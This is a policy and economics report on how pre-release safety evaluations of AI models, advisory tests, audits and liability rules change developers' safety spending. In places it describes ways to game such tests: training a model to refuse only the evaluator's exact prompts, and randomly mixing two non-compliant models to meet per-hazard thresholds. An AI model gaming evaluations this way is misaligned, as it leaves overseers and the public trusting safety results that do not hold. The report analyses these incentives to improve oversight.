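# How pre-deployment safety evaluations change developers' own safety investment

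## What a release test is and who runs one for AI models

A pre-deployment evaluation tests an AI model before its developer releases it. Testers look for dangerous capabilities (such as skill at breaking into computer networks), unwanted behaviour, and weak safeguards, which are the training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Developers run many of these tests themselves, and in recent years government institutes and private organisations have begun to run them too. A developer that expects an outside test may spend more on safety because it wants to pass, or less because somebody else is now looking for the problems.

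Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in 2023, spent five months preparing one such test, Zero Energy, which simulates the computer network of a fictional company with sensitive research to protect. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours without human help. Nobody was defending the simulated network, and the institute ran the model without the safeguards that normally block help with attacks. The result therefore shows what the model can do under those conditions, but not what a member of the public could get the released version to do.

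In this report, the *evaluator* is the government institute, non-profit or paid auditor that runs the outside test. A *gate* is an outside evaluation whose result decides, or strongly affects, whether the developer releases the system. *Safety investment* is the money, staff, computing power and time that a developer spends to make a system less likely to cause harm. *Test-passing effort* is spending that raises the chance of passing without making the system safer. An example is training a model to refuse the exact requests in the evaluator's test when it still complies with the same requests in slightly different words. *Crowding out* is a fall in the developer's own safety investment that the gate causes, and *crowding in* is a rise.

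A release test can reduce the number of unsafe models that reach the public even if it leads the developer to invest less in safety. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a developer releases ten models without a release test, and two are unsafe. After a test is introduced, the developer invests less in safety, and three of its ten models are unsafe. If the evaluator catches two of the three, one unsafe model reaches the public instead of two. If the evaluator catches only one, two unsafe models still reach the public, and the test has only shifted some of the safety work from the developer to the evaluator.

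Developers can also spend more on safety without benefiting the public, if the extra money goes to the hazards the evaluator tests for and the harm comes from something else. Tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, have a similar gap. In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the researcher Sayash Kapoor says testers used to check a flight-booking agent by looking at whether it had booked the right flight. An agent could pass that check even if it had made a serious mistake along the way.

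### Veto, advice and audit

Outside evaluation comes in three arrangements, and each gives a developer different reasons to spend.

Under a *test with a veto*, the developer may not release the system until the evaluator passes it. If the system fails, the developer loses what it would have earned from the release, at least until it fixes the system and tries again. This gives the developer a strong reason to improve its odds of passing, but the reason applies equally to test-passing effort and safety investment, so the developer will probably choose whichever costs less.

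In an *advisory test*, the evaluator gives its findings to the developer, which decides whether to release the model. The findings can still influence that decision, because a developer that releases a model despite a written warning will look bad in court and in the press if something goes wrong. How bad depends on whether anyone else reads the warning. An advisory test is a gate only to the extent that its findings affect the decision. It is also a service to the developer, which gets skilled testers without paying them when a government institute does the work, and could shrink its own testing team as a result.

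An *audit of practices* examines the developer rather than a single model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define this as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. They want auditors to see training processes, records of how the company allocates its computing power, and governance documents, and to interview staff. Part of their reason is that a test at the point of release comes too late to prevent harm from a model that the company uses internally or that somebody steals, which can happen even if the developer never releases it.

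Audits appeal to people who care about safety investment because the auditor can look at the safety work directly. But Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could decay into "a checkbox exercise", in which developers would again put their effort into passing, this time by completing paperwork. They grade audits on four levels, according to how much the auditor has to take on the developer's word. Current audits reach only the lowest level, and they consider the top two not yet feasible.

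### The schemes in December 2026

None of the present schemes makes a release wait until an evaluator has passed the model.

| Scheme | Arrangement | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) | Advisory test | Voluntary agreements with five developers |
| US framework for hacking capability | Advisory test, with early government access to the most capable models | Voluntary, under an executive order |
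| UK AI Security Institute | Advisory test | Voluntary |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Developer's own evaluation, backed by a power to withdraw the model later | Binding |
| White House Accord | Audit of practices | Voluntary |
| Illinois audits | Audit of practices | State law, from 2028 |

The US government's evaluator is a small unit of the Commerce Department, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Developers also supply versions with reduced safeguards, and the new agreements allow testing in classified settings. None of the agreements gives the centre the power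 to block a release.

Its position has weakened since. The unit is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report that three senior officials would move to the White House. In November two former officials told Associated Press that the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. The centre had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year (about an eighth of its British counterpart's), and it had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more money and standing. The end of publication may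 matter most for developers' incentives, because a company risks little embarrassment by ignoring a finding that outsiders cannot read.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a separate scheme for testing AI models' hacking capability. Government agencies build a classified benchmark and set the score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Participating developers then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to a first group of "trusted partners". An earlier draft of the order had 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Officials finished the framework by its August deadline, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). The White House had still not published it in September, according to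 CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The benchmark measures capability, so a model that crosses the threshold has not failed in the usual sense. Crossing it leads to a request for access. Because the questions are secret, a developer cannot easily prepare for them or tell which safety work would count. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. TechTarget doubts whether the scheme will stay voluntary in practice for companies that hold or want federal contracts.

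There is some reason for the doubt, because the US government has already stopped a model by another route. In June 2026 it used export-control law to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled them for all users. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that, as Anthropic understood it, officials believed someone could get round a safeguard in Fable 5. Anthropic answered that a narrow weakness of this kind should not force the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users. Days before the order, it had called for the government to have the power to block models with unacceptable risks. Although the order came after release and outside any testing scheme, a developer estimating the consequences of a bad finding has good reason to consider it.

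Britain's AISI relies on developers' permission to test models before release. Politico reported that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had tested them (summarised in Mint, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). The institute did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which the company said was available only to organisations in the United States. Its director told a parliamentary committee chair in a letter that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped the request, but neither the administration nor the two companies had commented when The Straits Times covered the news (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI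 models*, 2026). The institute still publishes findings, including Zero Energy, so its advice can reach customers and legislators as well as the developer.

The EU's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it treats as posing "systemic risk", to evaluate their own models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand information and can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also impose fines and, if it finds a serious risk, require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These enforcement powers apply from August 2026. Developers don't need the Commission's approval before release, but they risk losing a product already on sale. That gives them a reason to invest in safety beforehand, though the strength of that reason depends on how likely they think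 the Commission is to investigate.

**The White House Accord.** On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces its four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into systems.
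2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the controls and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside assessors.

This is an audit of practices, and it covers training, well before any release. It is also a very loose audit. The signatories will work out standards among themselves at regular meetings, and the Accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Trump called the commitments "morally binding". The text leaves room for Congress or regulators to turn the steps into law later.

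According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January. As of November, the administration had not said how it would monitor any of this, and Associated Press notes that developers can limit an outside evaluator's access or deny it altogether. In the same article, Logan Koepke of the civil-rights group Upturn asks what government testing is for if the largest companies hire their own evaluators. His question is a version of the crowding-out worry that one outside check may displace another.

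Illinois's audits of AI developers are due to start in 2028, so no developer has been through one yet. Other places may follow. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries also want mandatory audits.

### Why the effect is hard to observe

Developers do not publish comparable figures for safety spending over time, which would be the most direct evidence of whether testing raises or lowers it. Even if they opened their accounts, it would be hard to agree on what to count. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests may also make it a more reliable product, and an engineer who builds monitoring tools may serve both the security and sales teams. Brundage and colleagues grant that many leading developers invest substantially in safety and security, but describe the details as "largely opaque"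 to outsiders. Test results are little better as evidence, since developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on private information. Outsiders often cannot tell whether someone softened or withheld a bad finding.

Even with better data, nobody could observe the same developer in the same year both with and without the test. Researchers could instead compare tested and untested developers, but all five companies with agreements at the American centre chose to sign. Companies that sign may already have cared more about safety or had more to fear from bad publicity. OpenAI and Anthropic signed before the other three, which allows a comparison based on timing. But the months after May 2026 also brought an executive order, the recall of two Anthropic models and the Accord, and any of these could have changed safety budgets by itself.

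The British institute's missed test of Mythos 5.1 comes closer to an experiment, because the reason for it may have had little to do with Anthropic's own safety work. But it is only one model, and Anthropic had probably done most of its safety work on it before anyone knew that the institute would not test it. Simple before-and-after comparisons are unreliable in general, because a developer that expects a test starts to adjust months ahead, and the "before" figures then include part of the effect. Economists who study gates therefore often begin with a formal model, in which they can compare what the same developer spends with and without the test.

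## A screening model of one developer and one test

A screening model is a formal model in which a test separates safe products from unsafe ones when nobody can see their safety directly. The one below is an illustration made for this report, with invented numbers. It has one developer, one AI system and one evaluator, and the developer chooses only how much to spend on safety.

The developer chooses s, the probability that its system is safe, at a cost of cs²/2. A higher c makes safety more expensive, and the square makes each equal increase in s cost more than the last. With c = 20, going from s = 0 to s = 0.1 costs 0.1, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 costs 1.7. The developer must release the system or submit it for testing before learning whether it is safe. Releasing it earns R, the release value. If the system is unsafe, the developer also bears L, its own loss from liability, lost customers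 and damaged reputation, but it does not take harm to others into account.

Without a gate the developer releases the system and expects to earn

R − (1 − s)L − cs²/2.

A small increase in s saves L per unit of s and costs cs per unit. The developer raises s until the two are equal, at s = L/c. R does not affect this choice because the developer earns it whether or not the system is safe.

Now suppose an evaluator tests the system, and the developer earns nothing if it fails. The test makes two kinds of error. It fails a safe system with probability α, the false alarm rate, and passes an unsafe system with probability β, the miss rate. A safe system therefore earns R with probability 1 − α, and an unsafe one earns R − L with probability β. The developer expects

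s(1 − α)R + (1 − s)β(R − L) − cs²/2,

and its best choice is

s = [(1 − α − β)R + βL]/c.

The gate raises investment above L/c exactly when (1 − α − β)R exceeds (1 − β)L. With a perfect test (α = β = 0), the condition is that R exceeds L.

This is because the gate changes what the developer loses if its system is unsafe. Without a gate, the developer loses L. A perfect gate blocks the release, so the developer forgoes R instead. The gate therefore increases the developer's safety effort if R is greater than L.

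The gate changes s by [(1 − β)(R − L) − αR]/c. A higher miss rate (β) shrinks the first term towards zero, so a careless evaluator weakens the gate's effect, but misses alone never turn a rise in investment into a fall. False alarms (α) always reduce investment, because a developer that has done the safety work may still lose the release.

### Two developers

Take R = 10, c = 20, α = 0.1 and β = 0.3. A low-loss developer has L = 4, perhaps because its customers would forgive an accident or the victims could not sue. A high-loss developer has L = 12.

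| | Low-loss developer (L = 4) | High-loss developer (L = 12) |
|---|---|---|
| s without the gate | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| s with the gate | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Chance of an unsafe release without the gate | 80% | 40% |
| Chance of an unsafe release with the gate | 19% | 16% |
| Chance of a safe release without the gate | 20% | 60% |
| Chance of a safe release with the gate | 32% | 43% |
| Expected profit without the gate | 6.4 | 1.6 |
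| Expected profit with the gate | 3.1 | 1.7 |

For the low-loss developer, the formula with the gate gives (0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 4)/20 = 0.36, so investment rises. For the high-loss developer, it gives (0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 12)/20 = 0.48, so investment falls. The high-loss developer still releases far fewer unsafe systems, because the evaluator stops 70% of them, which outweighs the drop in investment. The high-loss developer also releases fewer safe systems to the public.

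A gate can reduce the developer's safety investment so much that unsafe releases become more likely, even with the evaluator's test. If L is 18, the developer without a gate sets s = 0.90 and releases an unsafe system 10% of the time. With the gate it sets s = 0.57, and the chance of an unsafe release rises to about 13%. With these numbers, the gate begins to increase that chance at an L of about 17.4. This requires a very careful developer and a test that misses many unsafe systems. It is also close to the limit of the cases the model allows, because at L = 18 the developer barely breaks even without the gate.

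The profit rows indicate which developers would volunteer for testing. The gate costs the low-loss developer half its profit. When R exceeds L, even an unsafe release is profitable, so blocking releases can only reduce profit. The high-loss developer gains slightly because the evaluator stops some releases that would have lost it money. For any numbers in the model, only a developer with L above R can gain from the gate, and every developer with L above R responds by investing less. A scheme that relied on self-interest alone would therefore sign up the developers whose safety investment it reduces. Real developers have other reasons to sign, such as goodwill with the government, and these could bring in low-loss developers too.

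### Repair and resubmission

A developer whose model fails would normally fix it and resubmit it. Suppose the test is perfect and the developer can make an unsafe system safe for a repair cost F, which is less than R. A safe system earns R straight away, and an unsafe one earns R − F after the repair. Safety work before the test now saves only the repair cost, so the developer chooses s = F/c. With F = 2 and c = 20, s is 0.10, lower than either developer chose without a gate. The developer submits a system that is probably unsafe and relies on the evaluator's testing to find what it needs to fix.

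No unsafe system is released in this case, but the effect on total safety spending depends on the developer. With the gate, either developer spends 0.1 before the test and expects to spend 1.8 on repairs (a 90% chance of paying 2), for a total of 1.9. That is nearly five times the 0.4 that the low-loss developer spent without the gate, but only about half the 3.6 that the high-loss developer spent. Someone who measured only spending before the test would report crowding out for both.

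An advisory test, such as the American and British ones, can have the same effect. A developer that learns from the test that its system is unsafe will repair it whenever the repair (F) costs less than the harm (L), so it too can spend less on early safety work.

With an imperfect test, the developer can also resubmit without repairing anything. If β is 0.3 and attempts are independent, an unsafe system has a 66% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, study a closely related problem, in which a company gathers evidence over time and stops whenever it likes. They look for rules under which a company with a bad product cannot expect to profit, however it decides when to stop. They prove that, when the reward comes at the end, the rules with this property are exactly those that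 pay in proportion to an *e-process*, a running score of the evidence whose expected value for a bad product is at most 1 whenever the company stops.

The probability that a bad product's score ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20. An evaluator that passed systems at a score of 20 would keep its miss rate at or below 5% through any number of rounds, as long as every round counted towards the score, including the developer's failures. But the screening model assumes that the product stays the same. A repaired AI model is a different product and would need a new score, so a developer could try to get one by making a trivial change and calling it a repair.

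### The pass mark

In the model so far, a system is either safe or unsafe. Many tests instead produce a score, and the evaluator must choose a pass mark. Suppose a system's safety can take any value, its score equals its safety plus random noise, and it passes if the score reaches the mark. A little more safety then helps the developer only if it turns a fail into a pass, which is unlikely unless the system is close to the mark. The reward for a small improvement, per unit of safety, is R times the density of the noise at the distance between the system's safety and the mark. With R = 10 and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, this reward is 4.0 at the mark, 2.4 one unit away and 0.5 two units away.

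The test therefore gives developers far above or far below the pass mark little reason to make small improvements. A developer far above it passes almost every time, so its spending depends on its own loss L, much as it would without the test. A developer far below it almost never passes and so hardly ever releases the system. Neither R nor L gives it a reason to improve slightly, so it has to either improve a lot or give up.

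A more precise test concentrates the incentive near the pass mark. Halving the noise doubles the reward at the mark to 8.0 and nearly eliminates the reward two units away. Doubling the noise lowers the reward at the mark to 2.0 but raises the reward two units away to 1.2. A noisier test can therefore give a weak developer more reason to make small improvements, although the most accurate test is still the best at stopping unsafe systems.

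Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, obtain the same expression in a model of AI agents that operate in people's accounts on digital platforms. An agent that meets a risk standard is certified, and the platform then can't refuse it access just because it is automated. When the certifier measures risk with noise, the effect of investment on the chance of certification is the noise density at the agent's distance from the standard, multiplied by how much the investment lowers risk. When the certifier measures risk exactly and the standard requires more than the provider would otherwise do, a provider that certifies invests just enough to meet the standard. Providers with high costs don't certify.

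Zhang and Xu's work supports the mechanism but is weak evidence about safety investment, because they use one number for the provider's investment in both the agent's capability and its compliance with the rules. They acknowledge that their simulations cannot separate the two. A certification scheme could raise that number mostly by making agents more capable.

*Incentivizing Agents through Ratings* (2024) finds a similar split in a model where people or firms of differing ability invest in quality before a test. Under the standards it examines, everyone either fails or just meets the standard, and those with low ability would rather fail than invest enough to meet it. A high pass mark can therefore lead the developers that meet it to invest more in safety while discouraging others from trying.

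### Who comes forward

The developer in the basic model does not know whether its system is safe. Real developers run their own tests first and have some idea, so a gate can also change which developers submit a system.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with drug companies. A company knows whether its drug works, but the regulator doesn't. A clinical trial costs $10 million, and it leads to approval for 80% of drugs that work and 5% of drugs that don't. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug expects only $5 million in revenue from the trial, so it doesn't run one, and every approved drug works. If approval is worth $1 billion and the trial is unchanged, the same company expects a profit of $40 million and runs it. With 20 useless drugs for every good one, 56% of approved drugs would then be useless.

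Cutting the miss rate, the share of useless drugs that are approved, to 0.5% makes applying unprofitable again for a company with a useless drug. In the example, such a company decides not to apply only if the miss rate times the value of approval is less than the cost of the trial. When approval is worth $1 billion, the miss rate must be below 1%.

The same reasoning gives a discouraging result for AI models. Before the cost of preparing a submission, the low-loss developer above would expect to earn β(R − L) = 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 from submitting a system it knew to be unsafe, so it would hold back only if submitting cost more than 1.8. When a government institute tests for free, the developer's costs are staff time and delay, which are probably small next to the revenue from a leading model. The high-loss developer would not submit such a system even for free, because it would lose money if the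 system passed. In this setting, the developer's own loss is the main deterrent to submitting unsafe systems, and the price of the test has little effect.

A regulator could make the test stricter, but that would also keep out good products. In the model in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025), companies choose whether to apply and how large a trial to run, and their products range from poor to excellent. An easier standard leads companies with weaker products to apply. At a critical standard, applying is only just worthwhile for a company whose product is exactly as good as those already on the market. At that standard or any stricter one, no company with a worse product applies, so tightening the standard further turns away good products without stopping any more bad ones.

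Hossain and colleagues put rough public figures for drug costs and revenues into the model. The usual American threshold (a p-value of 0.05, meaning roughly that a drug no better than existing ones would pass 5% of the time) is about right for a drug with the median revenue in its category. For a cancer drug that earns about $5 billion, the critical threshold is between 0.1 and 0.2, so the current one may keep effective but less profitable drugs off the market. Because the critical threshold depends on revenue, a single pass mark for all AI developers would have the same problem. If it were strict enough to deter bad submissions from the largest companies, it could keep out good systems from small ones.

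Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, ask when a regulator can get every provider of a non-compliant AI model to stay out of the market and every provider of a compliant one to enter. The regulator sees only a finite sample of the model's outputs. They prove that this is possible only if any random mixture of non-compliant models also counts as non-compliant and a technical condition on borderline cases holds.

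Rules with several requirements often break this condition. Suppose a rule requires a model to refuse at least 60% of harmful requests about hacking and at least 60% about biology. One model refuses all the hacking requests and 40% of the biology requests, and another does the reverse. Both break the rule, but a provider that sends each request to one of the two at random refuses 70% in each field and complies without improving either model. If the regulator bans such mixtures, it also shuts out some honest providers whose results look the same. Release tests for advanced AI cover several hazards, so they are exposed to this problem whenever a model must meet a separate threshold for each hazard.

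A check before the main test can also change the pool of applicants. Koren (2023), in *The Gatekeeper Effect*, models job applicants who are unsure how well they fit a position and who take a demanding test only if they pass a first screen. The more accurate the screen, the lower the average quality of those who apply, because weak candidates expect it to reject them before they spend effort on the test. An accurate enough screen still improves the final decisions, but under some conditions a poor one makes them worse than having no screen. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a quick automated check before a long expert evaluation. A developer would then have less reason to hold back a model it had doubts about, because it would take little effort to find out whether those doubts were justified.

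### How large the miss rate is

The miss rate of 0.3 in the worked cases is invented. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates miss rates for suites of prompts that testers use in red-teaming, which means trying to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. If a model gives harmful answers to a fraction p of prompts, the probability that it gives none across n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1 in 1,000, this probability is 73% for a suite of 313 prompts and 59% for a suite of 520. Bringing it below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, and the largest of the eight suites that Kaur examined has 2,100.

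The same suites detect common failures well. If a failure occurs in 1 in 100 responses, a suite needs only 299 prompts to meet the 5% standard, and seven of the eight suites have that many. If it occurs in 1 in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts would miss it 37% of the time. A gate's miss rate can therefore be close to zero for common failures and close to one for a rare catastrophic failure in the same test.

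These figures are probably optimistic because they treat the prompts as independent. Suites usually contain families of similar prompts, and a model that refuses one prompt in a family tends to refuse the rest. Kaur estimates that with 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1 between answers, a suite of 520 prompts provides as much information as roughly 150 independent ones, or about 29% of its size. The harm rates are also assumptions, because developers have published few real ones.

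To see how a longer suite would affect investment, we assume that an unsafe system gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts and a safe one once in 10,000. A single harmful answer means failure, and R = 10, c = 20 and L = 12 as before.

| Prompts in the suite | False alarm rate | Miss rate | s, high-loss developer | Chance of an unsafe release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | – | 0.60 | 40% |
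| 313 | 3% | 73% | 0.56 | 32% |
| 3,000 | 26% | 5% | 0.38 | 3% |

The short suite hardly changes anything. The long suite almost eliminates unsafe releases, but it also cuts this developer's safety investment by more than a third, partly because a safe system now fails the test about a quarter of the time.

Kaur also considers lowering the miss rate by using skilled testers who adapt their attack to the model's answers. In an illustrative case where such a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign reduces the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. A fixed suite would need about 4,400 prompts to do as much at a rate of 1 in 1,000. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of safe models, also an illustrative figure, its failure would be only weak evidence of safety. Kaur notes that developers almost never report how often their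 testers succeed against a model known to have the dangerous capability. Without this figure, an outsider cannot work out the miss rate of a real gate.

### What the model leaves out

The developer in the model can improve its chance of passing only by making the system safer. Real developers can also spend money on passing the test without improving safety, which would raise the miss rate and leave less money for safety. The model also assumes that the developer cannot run its own tests. If it could, then without a gate a low-loss developer might ignore a bad result, but a high-loss developer would act on it, so the gate would prevent fewer unsafe releases than the table shows.

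In the model, R and L are also the same with and without the gate. In practice, a pass might attract customers, which would raise R and make safety more worthwhile. It might also give the developer a defence in court, which would lower L for the unsafe systems that the evaluator missed. Delaying release by several weeks for testing could reduce R even for a system that passes, especially if a rival releases first. The model counts only harm from release, so it leaves out harm from theft and internal use. Of these omissions, economists have studied liability and competition most closely, because courts and rivals can change L and R enough to reverse the result.

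## Models with liability, rival developers and downstream firms

The developer's own loss, L, rises if the law makes it pay for harm to people who never bought its product. A developer that faces no release test then invests more in safety. Regulators could therefore rely on liability instead of a release test, or use both.

### Testing, approval and liability

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model one developer, many households and a regulator. The developer first chooses how novel its system will be. Buyers value a more novel system more, but its expected harm to society is also greater. The developer then either sells the system to everyone at once or runs a *beta test*, selling it to a small group first to learn what harm it does. After this first period everyone knows the harm, and the developer decides whether to sell to the whole population.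 It suffers the same harm as any household but ignores the harm to others. A beta test exposes real users to the system, unlike the tests that government institutes run before release, but in the model it likewise lets the developer learn about the harm before full release.

An example with invented numbers shows how the developer's interests diverge from society's. A system brings its developer 10 in sales, which is all it is worth to its buyers, and does a harm of h to the developer and to each of nine households. The total harm is 10h, so society gains from the release only if h is below 1, while the developer gains as long as h is below 10.

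A regulator with a veto could block every system with h above 1. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that the developer would still choose too novel a design if the expected harm from approved systems rises with novelty. In the example, a system with h = 0.5 and one with h = 0.9 both win approval. Society gains 5 from the safer system and 1 from the other, while the developer gains 9.5 and 9.1. A slightly higher price for the more harmful system would make the developer prefer it. The choice of novelty is the closest thing in the model to a decision about safety investment, because a developer that chooses a more cautious design gives up revenue to reduce harm.

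Mandatory testing without an approval requirement leads to worse release decisions. The developer learns h but still releases the system if h is below 10.

Liability can solve both problems. If the developer must compensate all nine households, its profit becomes 10 − 10h, which equals society's gain. It then makes the right choices about design, testing and release without any gate. But this only works if the developer can pay. Suppose the law caps the payment at the developer's sales revenue. A system with h = 50 does 450 of harm to the households, but the developer pays only 10. Under this cap, the developer gives too little weight to the worst outcomes, so it chooses a design that is too novel and releases to everyone some systems that it should have tested first.

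Guerreiro and colleagues find that mandatory testing and capped liability together come close to the best outcome. The developer learns h from the test while very few people are using the system, so it knows what it will owe before it sells to everyone. If h is above 1, compensation and the developer's own share of the harm exceed its revenue, so it withdraws the system. It also withdraws if h is high enough for the cap to apply, because it would hand over all its revenue and still suffer h. The cap therefore never limits liability for a system that stays on the market, and the developer has no reason to risk a dangerous design. The regulator doesn't have to approve anything. The remaining drawback is that systems safe enough to release at once are delayed, but this loss is small if the test takes up a small part of a product's life.

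The result assumes that a trial with a tiny group reveals the harm exactly. Tests of AI models are much less reliable than this at detecting rare failures, as Kaur's calculations showed. If the test missed a serious hazard, the developer would release the system in good faith, and the cap would again limit what it paid.

### Why a later version favours approval

The same economists reach a different conclusion in the latest version of the paper (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They no longer assume a perfect test. In the new model, a larger trial is more likely to produce information, but some uncertainty remains even when it does. They also assume that the developer is more optimistic about harm than the rest of society, and that the regulator can't observe how optimistic it is.

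Liability now fails even without a cap on damages, because an optimistic developer doesn't expect to pay much. A developer that is certain its system is harmless will release it however high the damages are. The regulator could instead charge a fee in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. But the right fee also depends on the developer's beliefs, since they affect how many people it wants in the trial. If the regulator asked about those beliefs, the developer would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

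Limits on the number of users avoid this problem. In the first period, the regulator either allows full release or sets a maximum size for the trial. In the second, it looks at the results and either approves the system or orders its withdrawal. When the regulator wants a limited trial, every developer in the model wants to sell to more people than the regulator allows, so they all sell up to the limit. The regulator therefore gets the outcome it wants without knowing what any developer believes.

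An unregulated developer may run too large a trial because it ignores most of the harm to the people in it. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, as an example of a company limiting a release to learn about its risks. They note that when they first presented the paper, many people found this idea implausible.

The two versions appear to disagree about approval because they consider different decisions. In the 2023 version, the developer chooses a design before it seeks approval, and approval doesn't correct that choice. In the main model of the 2026 version, the system already exists, so only testing and release are left to decide. The 2026 result therefore supports the claim that an approval requirement can reduce harmful releases, but it doesn't show whether the developer invests more in safety. Under approval alone,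 an optimistic developer that could also choose its design would probably still choose one that is too risky.

In the 2023 version of the model, capped liability leads to the right release decision after the test because the developer then knows exactly what it will owe. This no longer holds in the 2026 version, where very large damages are still possible after a good test result and the developer ignores damages above the cap. Approval works in both versions because it doesn't depend on collecting money afterwards.

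Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that liability works well when developers know much more than the regulator, the two mostly agree about the risks, and courts can measure the harm and trace it to a particular model. They find approval better when developers and the regulator disagree widely about the risks, or when the damage could exceed what the developer can pay. Major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI from corporate liability policies, which makes developers less likely to be able to pay for a large accident.

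### How much liability adds to a gate

In the screening model, which is only a rough guide, a gate weakens the effect of liability on safety investment. Without a gate, raising L by 1 increases s, the probability that the system is safe, by 1/c. With a gate, s increases by only β/c, because the developer pays damages only when the evaluator misses an unsafe system. At the miss rate used earlier, β = 0.3, liability has 30% of its usual effect on investment, and with a perfect test it has no effect.

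A gate can also weaken liability if the law treats a pass as a defence. Suppose L consists entirely of damages, and a developer whose system has passed owes nothing. The other numbers are the same as before (R = 10, c = 20, α = 0.1 and β = 0.3).

| | Low-loss developer (L = 4) | High-loss developer (L = 12) |
|---|---|---|
| s without a gate | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| s with a gate and full liability | 0.36 | 0.48 |
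| s with a gate when a pass is a defence | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Chance of an unsafe release without a gate | 80% | 40% |
| Chance of an unsafe release with a gate and full liability | 19% | 16% |
| Chance of an unsafe release when a pass is a defence | 21% | 21% |

The defence halves the high-loss developer's investment compared with having no gate, though the evaluator still stops enough systems to reduce unsafe releases. It affects the low-loss developer much less, because that developer was investing mostly to pass the evaluation. If politicians offered such a defence to persuade developers to accept testing, it would appeal most to the developers with the most to lose in court, whose investment it would also cut most.

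If liability is capped at the revenue from the release, and the developer has nothing else to lose, then L is never greater than R and a perfect gate cannot reduce investment. Crowding out in the screening model therefore requires either that courts can award damages above the release's revenue or that the developer faces large losses from a damaged reputation and departing customers. Both are plausible for a company with many other products.

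### Withdrawal after release

A regulator can also let a product onto the market and remove it if it turns out badly. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, compare this with approval before sale and with liability. In their model, a company gathers costly evidence before launch, and more evidence arrives while the product is in use. They conclude that approval standards should be lenient wherever regulators use them. They recommend shielding a company from liability if its product greatly benefits people who don't pay for it, because the threat of damages could keep the product off the market. When these benefits are small, liability is useful because it discourages excessive experimentation.

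A lenient standard is easier to defend when the developer can withdraw a model after release. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but it can't recall one whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) have been published or stolen. Guerreiro and colleagues briefly consider releases that nobody can reverse. A limited release then has no value as a trial, and the regulator should allow only systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm. This makes testing before even a limited release more important.

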